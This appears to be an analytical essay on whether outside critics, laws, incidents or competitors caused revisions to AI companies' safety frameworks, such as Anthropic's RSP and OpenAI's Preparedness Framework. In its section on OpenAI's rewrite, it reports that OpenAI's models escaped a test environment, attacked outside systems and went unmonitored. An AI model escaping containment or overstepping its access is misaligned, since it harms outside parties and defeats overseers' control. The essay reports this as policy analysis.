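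The same scoring would work for OpenAI. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its recommendations on OpenAI's risk tests for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, together with OpenAI's follow-up. A recommendation should be scored as "declined" only if OpenAI said it refused or gave a reason for not acting, so that silence doesn't count as a decision.

### The threshold announcement of November 2026

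The events of November 2026, which concern the RSP's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, are harder to interpret. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported on 14 August that Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", with the private report that METR received. In that report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

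METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They published two documents on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

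On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the new text, which says Anthropic had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The company was agreeing with an outside evaluator that had reported a doubling five days earlier.

Anthropic wrote on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI significantly accelerating R&D. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reported that this disclosure was new in that day's filing, and that Anthropic was still assessing its data and had not found that any current model crossed the threshold. METR's publication came three days later, so it can't have caused the disclosure.

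METR's private work could still have influenced the filings. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's assessment, so it must have seen the text before 5 November, and METR had been interviewing Anthropic's staff for weeks before that. The important date is when METR first told Anthropic its conclusions. If that was in October, METR may have influenced both filings, and the publication date hardly matters.

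The main rival explanation is that METR and Anthropic were looking at the same numbers and could have reached the same conclusion without either persuading the other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had been raising its own published estimates, from at least 1.5 in one system card to about 1.7 in another, before METR gave its figure of about 1.9. On that trend, Anthropic would probably soon have announced that it had met the threshold even without an outside evaluator.

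After 2 November, METR could hardly have changed the direction of Anthropic's position, but it could have affected the timing of the announcement. If "imminently" meant a random day in the next 30, the chance that the announcement would fall within the five days after METR's publication was 5/30, so the timing multiplies the odds of influence by at most six. Even six is too high, because Anthropic was also releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 that week and had to assess it against the same threshold. Anthropic wrote in the system card of 9 November that it didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner explains that this is compatible with the next day's filing, which was about the direction of the company's research rather than one model.

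Anthropic's stated grounds don't settle the question either. It based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". METR had measured the rate of progress and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic could have taken both points from METR or from its own data.

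Public reaction may also have had an effect. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, from METR's assessment and the RSP, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. If such comments made it embarrassing to leave "may imminently meet" in a prospectus, then METR's publication did influence the announcement, through commentators.

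| Evidence | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A draft with "have met" from before METR shared its estimate | METR did not cause the determination |
| A draft that changed to "may imminently meet" just after METR shared its estimate | METR probably influenced the filing of 2 November |
| An internal memo that relies on METR's analysis to justify the determination | METR contributed to the determination |
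| New internal results between 2 and 10 November that pushed Anthropic's own estimate up | The data were probably enough without METR |
| A decision date that Anthropic had fixed before 5 November | METR's publication did not affect the timing |
| Messages from 5 to 10 November about how the old wording now looked | METR's publication affected the timing |

Without any such record, the claim that METR forced Anthropic to make the change has little support. METR may well have contributed, since its staff spent eleven weeks questioning Anthropic's staff on exactly this subject, but no public evidence proves it.

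The prospectus is also not a safety document, and Anthropic's determination did not change the text of the RSP. The next Risk Report will be a better test, because METR objected to a particular passage in the August one. If Anthropic follows its schedule, the new report should appear by mid-February 2027, and Anthropic could use it to revise the August estimate and explain why. The RSP may change as well. According to 杨, Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models. The idea predates METR's publication, so METR's published findings can't have prompted it.

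### How far invited review generalises

Anthropic chose METR for these reviews, and people from the two organisations had worked together since before the first RSP. Companies usually invite reviewers they expect to find reasonable, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has some reason to ask for things the company can deliver. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

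The record may also be incomplete. Anthropic could veto the publication of METR's reviews in the spring of 2026, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the same right in October. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used it. Still, reviews that end in a quarrel are the most likely to go unpublished, and they are also the ones that would show the limits of a reviewer's influence. The October review is also harder to use for attribution because METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so there is no series of drafts to compare.

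For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions protect trade secrets, but they also hide whether METR gave Anthropic a new analysis or mainly confirmed an existing one, which readers need to know before attributing a change to METR.

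METR and Anthropic both gain if people believe that outside review works. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it accepts free use of the company's models. It also needs donors, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments. METR promised in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that its work would "feed directly into company risk management". Anthropic can point to the reviews as a sign that it listens. Their agreement that a review changed something is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two disinterested witnesses. Anthropic's embarrassing admission about its miscommunications is more convincing. METR's verdict that the evidence in the February report was inadequate also suggests that it wasn't just being polite to Anthropic.

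METR's record is limited evidence of uninvited critics' influence, because METR's reviewers had more access. They shared a chat channel with Anthropic staff, could comment directly on one of the drafts, and got answers to their questions. They learned of the miscounted survey answer only because Anthropic told them, and an outsider with just the published report could not have found it. Their documented successes are also edits to risk reports, which are easier to change than the RSP. Anthropic once revised a risk report within six days of receiving a draft review, but a change to the RSP needs the board's approval.

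It is no safer to infer the opposite, that only invited reviewers can change anything. When people objected to the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic changed course in about two days. Those critics were free to object publicly at any time, whereas METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that restricted when it could make a dispute public.

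## Laws and government commitments as rival explanations

A company sometimes makes the change a critic asked for because a law or a public pledge obliges it to. A close match between a critique and a revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique caused the revision until someone has checked what the company already had to do.

The investigator lists everything the law or pledge requires of a safety document, then looks for each item in the old and new versions. The law or pledge can explain only required items that appear in the new version but not the old one, so a critic may still have caused additions that go beyond the requirements. The investigator finally compares the new version's publication date with the dates on which the company first saw a draft of the law, the text became final and the duty took effect.

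Laws of this kind mostly specify which topics companies must cover. California, for example, requires companies to describe how they approach outside risk assessments, but a company could comply by describing a very limited use of them. So a company may add a section because of the law but decide what to write in it because of a critic.

### The Seoul pledge

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The companies promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company couldn't stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the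 model. The companies also promised to explain what part outsiders play in the process and to give public reasons when their approach changed.

Four more companies joined later. By METR's latest count, from December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

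Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had policies when the governments announced the pledge. At most nine of the other seventeen signatories published one because of it, so signing was not enough to produce a policy. The pledge probably had some effect, since METR lists no policy from a company that didn't sign. But companies willing to publish a policy were presumably also more willing to sign.

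The deadline had a clearer effect. Meta published its policy on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened, and Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of its framework the next day. If Google DeepMind had picked a random day from the 265 between the Seoul announcement and the Paris summit, the chance of landing in the last week would have been about 1 in 38. The summit very likely determined the release date, but it explains much less about the contents, because Google DeepMind already had a framework and the pledge left most details to the companies. A critic of version 1.0 whose point appeared in version 2.0 could still have a good claim to have influenced the wording.

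Version 1.0 is a harder case. The pledge may have prompted it, even though Google DeepMind dates it to 17 May 2024, four days before the governments announced the pledge. Sixteen companies and two governments must have needed time to agree on a text, so Google must have known for some time what it was about to sign. A company that expects to promise a framework has a good reason to publish one before the summit, because it will then have kept the promise by the time the summit starts.

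Timing therefore depends on when Google first learned what the pledge would probably contain. A dated draft of the commitments, or an internal message linking the release to Seoul, would settle whether the negotiations prompted version 1.0. Without either, the negotiations are a plausible cause, but Google also had another reason to publish because two of its main competitors already had policies.

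### What later laws and pledges require

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, who can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a signatory's framework must contain and how the signatory must update it. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives the dates when the duties and their enforcement begin.

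California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's governor signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended version closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes rules on reviews and justifications that match those in SB 53.

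The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

| | Main dates | Rule on updating | Rule on giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
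| Seoul commitments | Announced 21 May 2024; frameworks due by February 2025 | No fixed interval | Public reasons when the approach changes |
| EU Code of Practice | Final text 10 July 2025; AI Act duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Assessment at least every 12 months, sooner after some incidents | Changelog of "how and why" for every update |
| SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Review at least once a year | Published justification within 30 days of a material change |
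| RAISE Act | Final version signed 27 March 2026; in force 1 January 2027 | Review at least once a year | Published justification within 30 days of a material change |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | None reported | None reported |

The last column matters most for attribution, because a company that has to justify a revision creates evidence about its cause. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This makes a made-up justification riskier than a made-up explanation on a podcast. But a company can leave out a critic's role without saying anything false. SB 53 requires a reason for the change, and "to reflect current best practice" might well be enough even if a critic's email prompted the revision.

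The EU's rule covers small edits as well as material ones. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office the full framework and its updates within five business days of confirming them. Outsiders may see only a summary, so the most informative changelog may not be public.

Pledges are less dependable than laws. Anthropic promised in Seoul to explain changes to its approach, but its changelog gives no reasons for version 3.2 of the RSP, which gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust new powers over external review.

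When several laws require the same thing, matching a revision to their requirements can't show which law prompted it. A framework section on outside assessment would fit both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 is the more likely cause of a 2026 revision because the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, although a company may prepare early. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new state office can write rules under the act, so New York's requirements may later differ from California's.

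It is easy to give the accord too much credit, since companies already did some of what it calls for. Anthropic had promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it follows the RSP's procedures, and OpenAI already had a board committee on safety and security. If Anthropic now extended its outside review to whether its safeguards work, the change would match the accord, but it would also address the complaint in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that company frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and left the companies to police themselves. A signatory could ignore it at little legal risk, so it is a weaker rival explanation than a statute would be.

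Outsiders can't tell whether a company has revised its safety policy to fit the federal framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, because the framework is secret. The government wrote it after an executive order in June 2026. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before a briefing in August. In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) published a coalition letter asking the president to release it.

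### OpenAI's legal document and Anthropic's voluntary one

OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May as an explanation of how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements". In the text, OpenAI describes the document as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. Few companies state a document's purpose this clearly, and comparing the text with the laws supports OpenAI's description.

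| Passage in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Closest match |
|---|---|
| Severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | SB 53, which has the same figures but also counts serious injuries |
| Loss of control includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them | SB 53, which lists the same four crimes |
| Harmful manipulation is one of four risk categories | The EU Code, which requires it |
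| A changelog with justifications, published within 30 days | The EU Code for the changelog, SB 53 for the 30 days |
| The top cyber tier refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework |

The first row is especially strong evidence of the law's influence because OpenAI's own policy sets a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI used California's figures in a document it wrote for California, so the law is enough to explain them without a critic's influence. The last row can't be credited to either law because OpenAI had already used the phrase in April 2025, before either text was final.

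The timing fits the EU explanation slightly better than the California one. OpenAI published the document nine weeks before EU enforcement was due to begin and almost five months after California's SB 53 took effect. If OpenAI relied on another document to comply with SB 53 during those months, an investigator should compare that one too.

The law explains the change in the third row much better than outside criticism does, though the timing could easily lead someone to credit the critics. In 2025 thezvi and others objected when OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, and a year later harmful manipulation appeared in an OpenAI framework. The EU Code required that category, and OpenAI put it only in its legal document. OpenAI called its approach "exploratory", defined no tiers for manipulation though it had for the other three risks, and wrote that monitoring after release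 may work better than testing models beforehand. If the critics had changed OpenAI's mind, one would expect at least a threshold for manipulation, and probably a change to the Preparedness Framework.

The Code also complicates the case of Google DeepMind, which added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, 74 days after the Code's final text came out. Google had signed the Code, so it had to address manipulation somewhere, regardless of what thezvi had recommended. But OpenAI met the same requirement with a few exploratory paragraphs in a separate document, so the Code doesn't explain why Google DeepMind put a threshold in its main policy. Google DeepMind's own explanation, that it was building on its research, accounts for that better.

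Anthropic keeps its legal duties more separate from its main policy, the RSP, than OpenAI does. In version 3.4, Anthropic calls the RSP a "voluntary framework" and promises to handle legal requirements that go beyond it in separate documents. It also declines to use SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A legal duty is therefore less likely to explain an edit to the RSP than an edit to OpenAI's governance framework. But Anthropic also writes that the RSP "may serve some regulatory requirements", so a legal duty could still explain an edit to it.

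SB 53 may explain the promise in version 3.4 to disclose redactions in public Risk Reports. Under that law, a developer that redacts a document it publishes to comply with the law must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The new promise resembles a weaker form of that duty, which had already been in force for six months. Anthropic's lawyers may have brought the policy into line with what the company was already doing. A critic who had asked for the disclosure would need evidence against that explanation, such as a message showing that the request reached the drafters.

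A law can also make it easier for a developer to remove a topic from its voluntary policy. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic removed cyber operations, radiological weapons and nuclear weapons without giving a reason. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may no longer expect these risks to cause catastrophes. But SB 53 covers all three, and they also mention that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. So Anthropic could have dropped the topics from the RSP because it had to address them elsewhere.

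Law only partly explains the Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in the same version. Williams and Freund find their contents broadly consistent with what California and the EU expect companies to report. But the reports California requires on the risks of internal use go to a state office in confidence, so the duty to file them does not explain why Anthropic decided to publish its own.

### When a critic helped write the law

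Even when a law explains a revision better than a critic's objections do, the critic may have influenced the law. This claim of indirect influence requires both that the critic got a requirement into the law and that the requirement led to the revision. If the first part has a 30% chance of being true, and the second has an 80% chance given the first, the whole claim has only a 24% chance, even though the legal step is likely.

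The first part can be easier to investigate than a company's private drafting, because lawmakers often publish drafts. The EU released a third draft of its Code before the final version, so an investigator can see when a requirement first appeared and compare that date with the date of the critic's submission. The number of people involved is a harder problem. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions working groups open to all participants and planned workshops for AI companies, member states and civil society. If a dozen participants wanted the same clause, it would probably have been included even if one of them had not asked for it.

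Some critics had more direct access. Markus Anderljung, whom Williams and Freund thank for comments on their post about version 3.0, was one of the Code's vice-chairs. METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports, also provides technical assistance to the European AI Office. Either could have influenced a company through the law as well as through direct criticism. But holding such a role doesn't prove that a critic wrote a particular clause. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who worked on the Code wrote of "difficult trade-offs", so even a vice-chair presumably had to accept some clauses they would have written differently.

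Someone who only tells lawmakers that AI is dangerous may help pass SB 53 without criticising any company's policy. The California legislature did criticise companies' policies, writing in its findings for SB 53 that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". This objection has a known date and came from an outside body that could make companies respond. The findings also credit an expert working group with recommending sound principles, so the group has a better claim than most to have influenced the law, though not necessarily any particular clause.

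The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, wrote that companies had published and updated fuller safety frameworks "as US/EU compliance deadlines near". It could have presented the frameworks as a response to its own grades, and its account is more believable because it didn't. However, the institute also campaigns for regulation, so it benefits when people think regulation works.

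### When the companies came first

A law may match a developer's policy because lawmakers copied the policy. California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made such policies an "industry best practice".

The old version of a safety document is essential to the matching test because it shows what the document contained before the law. SB 53 requires developers to describe their capability thresholds, but Anthropic has had such thresholds since 2023, so the law can't explain them. To be safe, an investigator should compare the law with the last version the company published before the law's first public draft. If something was already in that version, lawmakers may have taken it from the company.

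Companies also try to shape laws directly. In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation, in the same week that its chief executive met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). If Congress passed a law like the one OpenAI proposed and OpenAI then revised its policy "to comply", the law would be a poor explanation for any change OpenAI had already wanted. It could still explain why OpenAI made the change that year or couldn't later reverse it.

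In its governance framework, OpenAI credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies. METR's idea led to company policies, lawmakers used those policies as a model, and OpenAI wrote its framework to comply with the resulting laws. METR therefore deserves part of the credit for the framework's existence, but for an idea rather than a critique, as with the first RSP.

A critique can also have a longer effect when lawmakers copy the change it led to. If a critic persuaded a company to add a clause in 2024 and a statute later required the same thing, the company could no longer simply drop the clause. The critique would have helped prevent a deletion, but comparing published versions cannot show this.

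## Internal research, incidents and competitors as rival explanations

Companies also revise safety documents when no law requires it. They may have found a rule unworkable, changed their view of a risk after a test result, responded to damage done by a model, or seen a useful clause in a competitor's document. Any of these can lead to the edit a critic was asking for, but each should leave different evidence.

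| Cause | Trace it should leave | What would point to a critic instead |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of applying the policy | Internal notes on the problem, and an edit that fixes it | Staff knew of the problem for months and started editing only when a critique arrived |
| Internal research | A dated result, and new text that follows from it | The company began the research because of the critique |
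| An incident | An incident review, and edits that would have helped prevent the incident | Edits that fix a fault critics had named and the incident did not expose |
| A competitor | Details shared with the competitor's policy, or a reference to it | The critic had proposed the same details first |

### What Anthropic learned from its first RSP

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of the RSP in October 2024, it also reviewed how well it had followed the first version. It listed four shortfalls. It had finished a round of tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy's text, which the policy required on one reading. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as keeping the best of several attempts at a task. And in one area, staff hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer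 the policy called for, a safety margin for growth in the scale of training.

This is good evidence that internal experience caused the related edits, because much of that experience was private. Nobody outside Anthropic could have complained about a three-day delay before the company disclosed it. But the ambiguity about placeholder tasks was in a public document, so any careful reader could have pointed it out. An outsider could also have argued that nobody knew how to measure a sixfold buffer.

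At least one critic had written about the spacing of Anthropic's tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which responded to the framework's first version, compared how much each company let training compute grow between tests. In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. The critic argued that risks could therefore change over a threefold increase or less, so Anthropic's approach was potentially unsafe and OpenAI's was wiser.

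Anthropic instead doubled the time between tests from three months to six, and it judged the missing buffer a minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. The critic was writing about compute and the new interval is in months, so the two don't directly contradict each other. Still, this critique is unlikely to have caused the longer interval. A more likely cause would be a message from before October 2024 telling Anthropic that three months was too short for good tests. METR had advised the company on some of its tests, so its correspondence would be a sensible place to look for one.

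Experience explains why Anthropic changed the interval better than it explains why the interval doubled. The company wrote that the three extra days had allowed better tests, which supports a short grace period, but doubling the interval needs another reason. Perhaps the whole cycle was rushed, or perhaps Anthropic wanted to spend less time on testing. One of the two lessons it drew from its review was that its policies needed more flexibility, which a company would want in either case.

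None of the four shortfalls explains why Anthropic demoted the threshold for autonomous replication in the same version. The company may have decided that the threshold was too low, meaning that a model could cross it without being dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. Test results or memos from 2024 could confirm this, and might also show whether METR reached the same view first.

### A test result that led to a rule

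Anthropic's Risk Reports show how a developer's own finding can shape its policy. Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic had to write an argument about misalignment only once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold. It therefore promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, even if it seemed to be below the threshold.

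On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published the report on Opus 4.6 and repeated the finding, adding that its assessments had become "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0, which requires Risk Reports covering all of Anthropic's deployed models, took effect two weeks later. The new rule follows from the finding, because a duty that begins at a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, and a regular report avoids that problem.

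The finding most likely explains why Anthropic made such reports routine, but it doesn't explain where the idea for them came from. Anthropic wrote its pilot report, about Opus 4 and 4.1, before Opus 4.5 existed, and Karnofsky dates his push for a new policy to February 2025. METR's review of the pilot may also have helped convince the company that the reports were worth writing.

A critique can also influence a safety document indirectly, by prompting the company to do its own research. If outside complaints about persuasion had led Google DeepMind to begin the research behind its manipulation threshold, they would have contributed to the threshold, and the company's own explanation would still be true. An investigator therefore needs to know when and why the research began, which is harder to find out than when the company published it.

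### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's August 2026 announcement that it would revise the Preparedness Framework came after both an incident and an internal finding.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and attacked outside systems |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
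| 18 August | OpenAI announces new safeguards and a revision of the framework |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient under the existing framework |
| 28 September | OpenAI is "working on a framework to codify these practices" |
| 9 November | OpenAI's safety posts since 7 October include no new Preparedness Framework |

The September phrase comes from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and it may refer to a separate document about training. OpenAI's *Safety* page, which lists the company's posts, includes a 29 October update to the Model Spec, but that document is about how models should behave. OpenAI therefore appears not to have published the rewritten framework by 9 November. Until it does, an investigator can study why OpenAI decided to revise the framework, but can't attribute any particular edit to a cause.

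The breach explains some of OpenAI's new practices very well. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Immediately after the breach, it also paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. These measures closely address the failure, and a critic who had asked for more monitoring in general could not have known about this particular gap.

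Axios paraphrased OpenAI as telling reporters that its new safety measures were "not simply a reaction" to the breach but part of a broader tightening as models improved. The word "simply" means the statement does not rule out the breach as one of the causes. The statement was also about the safety measures as a whole, so it is weak evidence about the framework in particular.

A company may prefer to describe a change as part of a broader plan because "reaction" suggests that it was caught unprepared. OpenAI gave the breach more prominence in a later policy proposal, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, where it wrote that its investigations of the breach and of other misaligned behaviour showed why the whole industry needed stronger standards. The two statements are compatible, but in the second OpenAI was arguing for government action, and the breach helped its case.

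The finding about Astra explains the decision to revise the framework better than the breach does. In version 2, OpenAI had written that if a model reached the Critical cyber threshold, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, which it left for later. Astra therefore gave OpenAI a pressing reason to write that standard, since its own rule would otherwise have blocked the model. This fits OpenAI's explanation on 18 August that signals from "upcoming model progress" made clear it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

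The breach might also have been enough to cause a revision. Version 2 reserved its strictest rules on development for Critical models, and OpenAI had not put any model in that category when the breach happened, so the breach exposed a gap in the framework. But on 7 August, 17 days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) still presented the framework as a success. It said the framework had "already guided us through other capability transitions" and didn't mention a rewrite. Something may have changed the company's mind in the next eleven days, or it may have already decided on a rewrite and not said so. Dated internal messages would show which of these happened.

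Press accounts of a company's motives need checking against what the company wrote. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The reporters took this to suggest that OpenAI's model Astra was showing signs of misalignment. Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Anyone who relied on the reporters' interpretation would have added a cause that OpenAI's later account does not support.

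Critics had identified some weaknesses long before the breach. Besides its complaints about misalignment, ailabwatch objected in April 2025 that OpenAI's new framework didn't specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI did not revise the framework in the next sixteen months, so the objection evidently didn't prompt a revision by itself. It could still affect the next version if the drafters revisit old criticism now that they have to rewrite the document.

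This objection will be a useful test because the breach gave OpenAI obvious reasons to write rules on monitoring and isolation, but less reason to state a required level of confidence. If the new framework states one, it will be reasonable to credit ailabwatch with some influence. The case for that would be weaker if OpenAI expressed the requirement through safety cases, which it already calls its "north star" for training, because many people have recommended them.

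### Competitive pressure and OpenAI's adjustment clause

Competition can lead a company to loosen its policy to keep up, or to copy something from a rival. Critics mostly ask for stricter rules, so a revision that loosens them is more likely to come from competitive pressure than from outside criticism.

A competitor can quickly replace a company that refuses something on safety grounds. In March 2026, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the US Defense Department had cut its use of Anthropic's model Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. But such pressure is nearly always present, so it could be offered as the explanation for any weakened clause in any year. A good explanation of a particular edit has to connect it to something datable, such as a competitor's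 release or an internal memo about a lost customer.

The clause on competitors that OpenAI added to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 should make it easier to tell when a competitor's release led OpenAI to lower its safeguards. Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards because of a competitor's release, it must "rigorously confirm" that the competitor lacks comparable protections. It must also announce the adjustment and share information showing that its own safeguards are still stronger.

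If OpenAI used the clause, it should therefore have publicly linked the lower safeguards to a competitor. Developers have no duty to announce most other causes of a change. If OpenAI made no such statement, either it didn't use the clause or it broke its own rule. In September 2026, OpenAI argued that it could safely release Astra because its own safeguards were strong enough, and it did not invoke the clause.

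OpenAI may have written the clause in response to competitive pressure, since its reasons for version 2 included the "growing number of labs producing frontier AI models". It could also have got the idea from Anthropic, which had included a similar exit in the RSP six months earlier. However, Anthropic's exit also covered a competitor that was about to pass a threshold, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that the competitor has already acted. OpenAI credited Anthropic elsewhere in the same document but not for this clause, so the evidence of copying is weak.

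### Telling imitation from convergence

Companies with the same problem often write similar rules without reading each other's. For example, *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which all involve senior people in decisions about dangerous models. At Anthropic, high-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind can send its response plans to several internal councils, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. The arrangements share a purpose but few details, as one would expect if each company had adapted the idea to its own structure.

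Companies' safety policies can also resemble each other because the companies share an adviser. The three policies covered in an early edition of METR's comparison all set conditions for halting development and expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. METR had promoted such policies since 2023, so the companies may have followed METR rather than one another.

Imitation is easier to show when details match, as they do between OpenAI's criteria and Meta's. It is also more plausible when the first company wanted others to copy it. In the October 2024 review, Anthropic wrote that it had aimed to offer an example from which others might "draw inspiration". OpenAI adopted its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports six months later and acknowledged the parallel with Anthropic.

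Nuclear and radiological weapons are a harder case. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking these risks under its main thresholds and moved them to a list for further research. Anthropic removed them from the RSP ten months later. Anthropic might have been following OpenAI, but it also removed cyber operations, which OpenAI kept, so imitation could explain at most part of the change. OpenAI had argued that the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material is hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. These reasons apply to any developer, so Anthropic's staff could have reached the same conclusion on their own.

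Imitation also can't explain a change that moves a company away from its rivals. On 14 August 2026, four days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. OpenAI therefore can't have been copying Anthropic when it slowed down. Axios called the contrast "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two.

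### When one event prompts both the critique and the revision

A critic and a developer often respond to the same event, which creates the *common-cause problem*. The critic can publish within days, while the developer needs weeks or months to revise a policy. The critic's proposals then come before the revision and closely resemble it, even if nobody at the company read them.

The Hugging Face breach has already made it possible to credit a critique for a change that the breach itself may have caused. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that considers OpenAI's corporate restructuring a major loss for the public, published an update calling the breach the "most significant test yet" of the arrangement under which a safety committee can halt the release of OpenAI's models. If the next Preparedness Framework gives that committee a larger role, the group could point to its September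 critique and the matching revision that followed, but the breach would have given OpenAI the same reason to make the change. OpenAI had also announced the revision in August, so the September update can't have prompted the decision to revise.

A made-up example shows how misleading the pattern can be. Suppose a developer has an incident in one month out of ten. In months with an incident, critics publish an objection 90% of the time and the developer starts a revision 50% of the time. In the other months, the figures are 20% and 5%. The critics have no influence, so within each kind of month objections and revisions happen independently.

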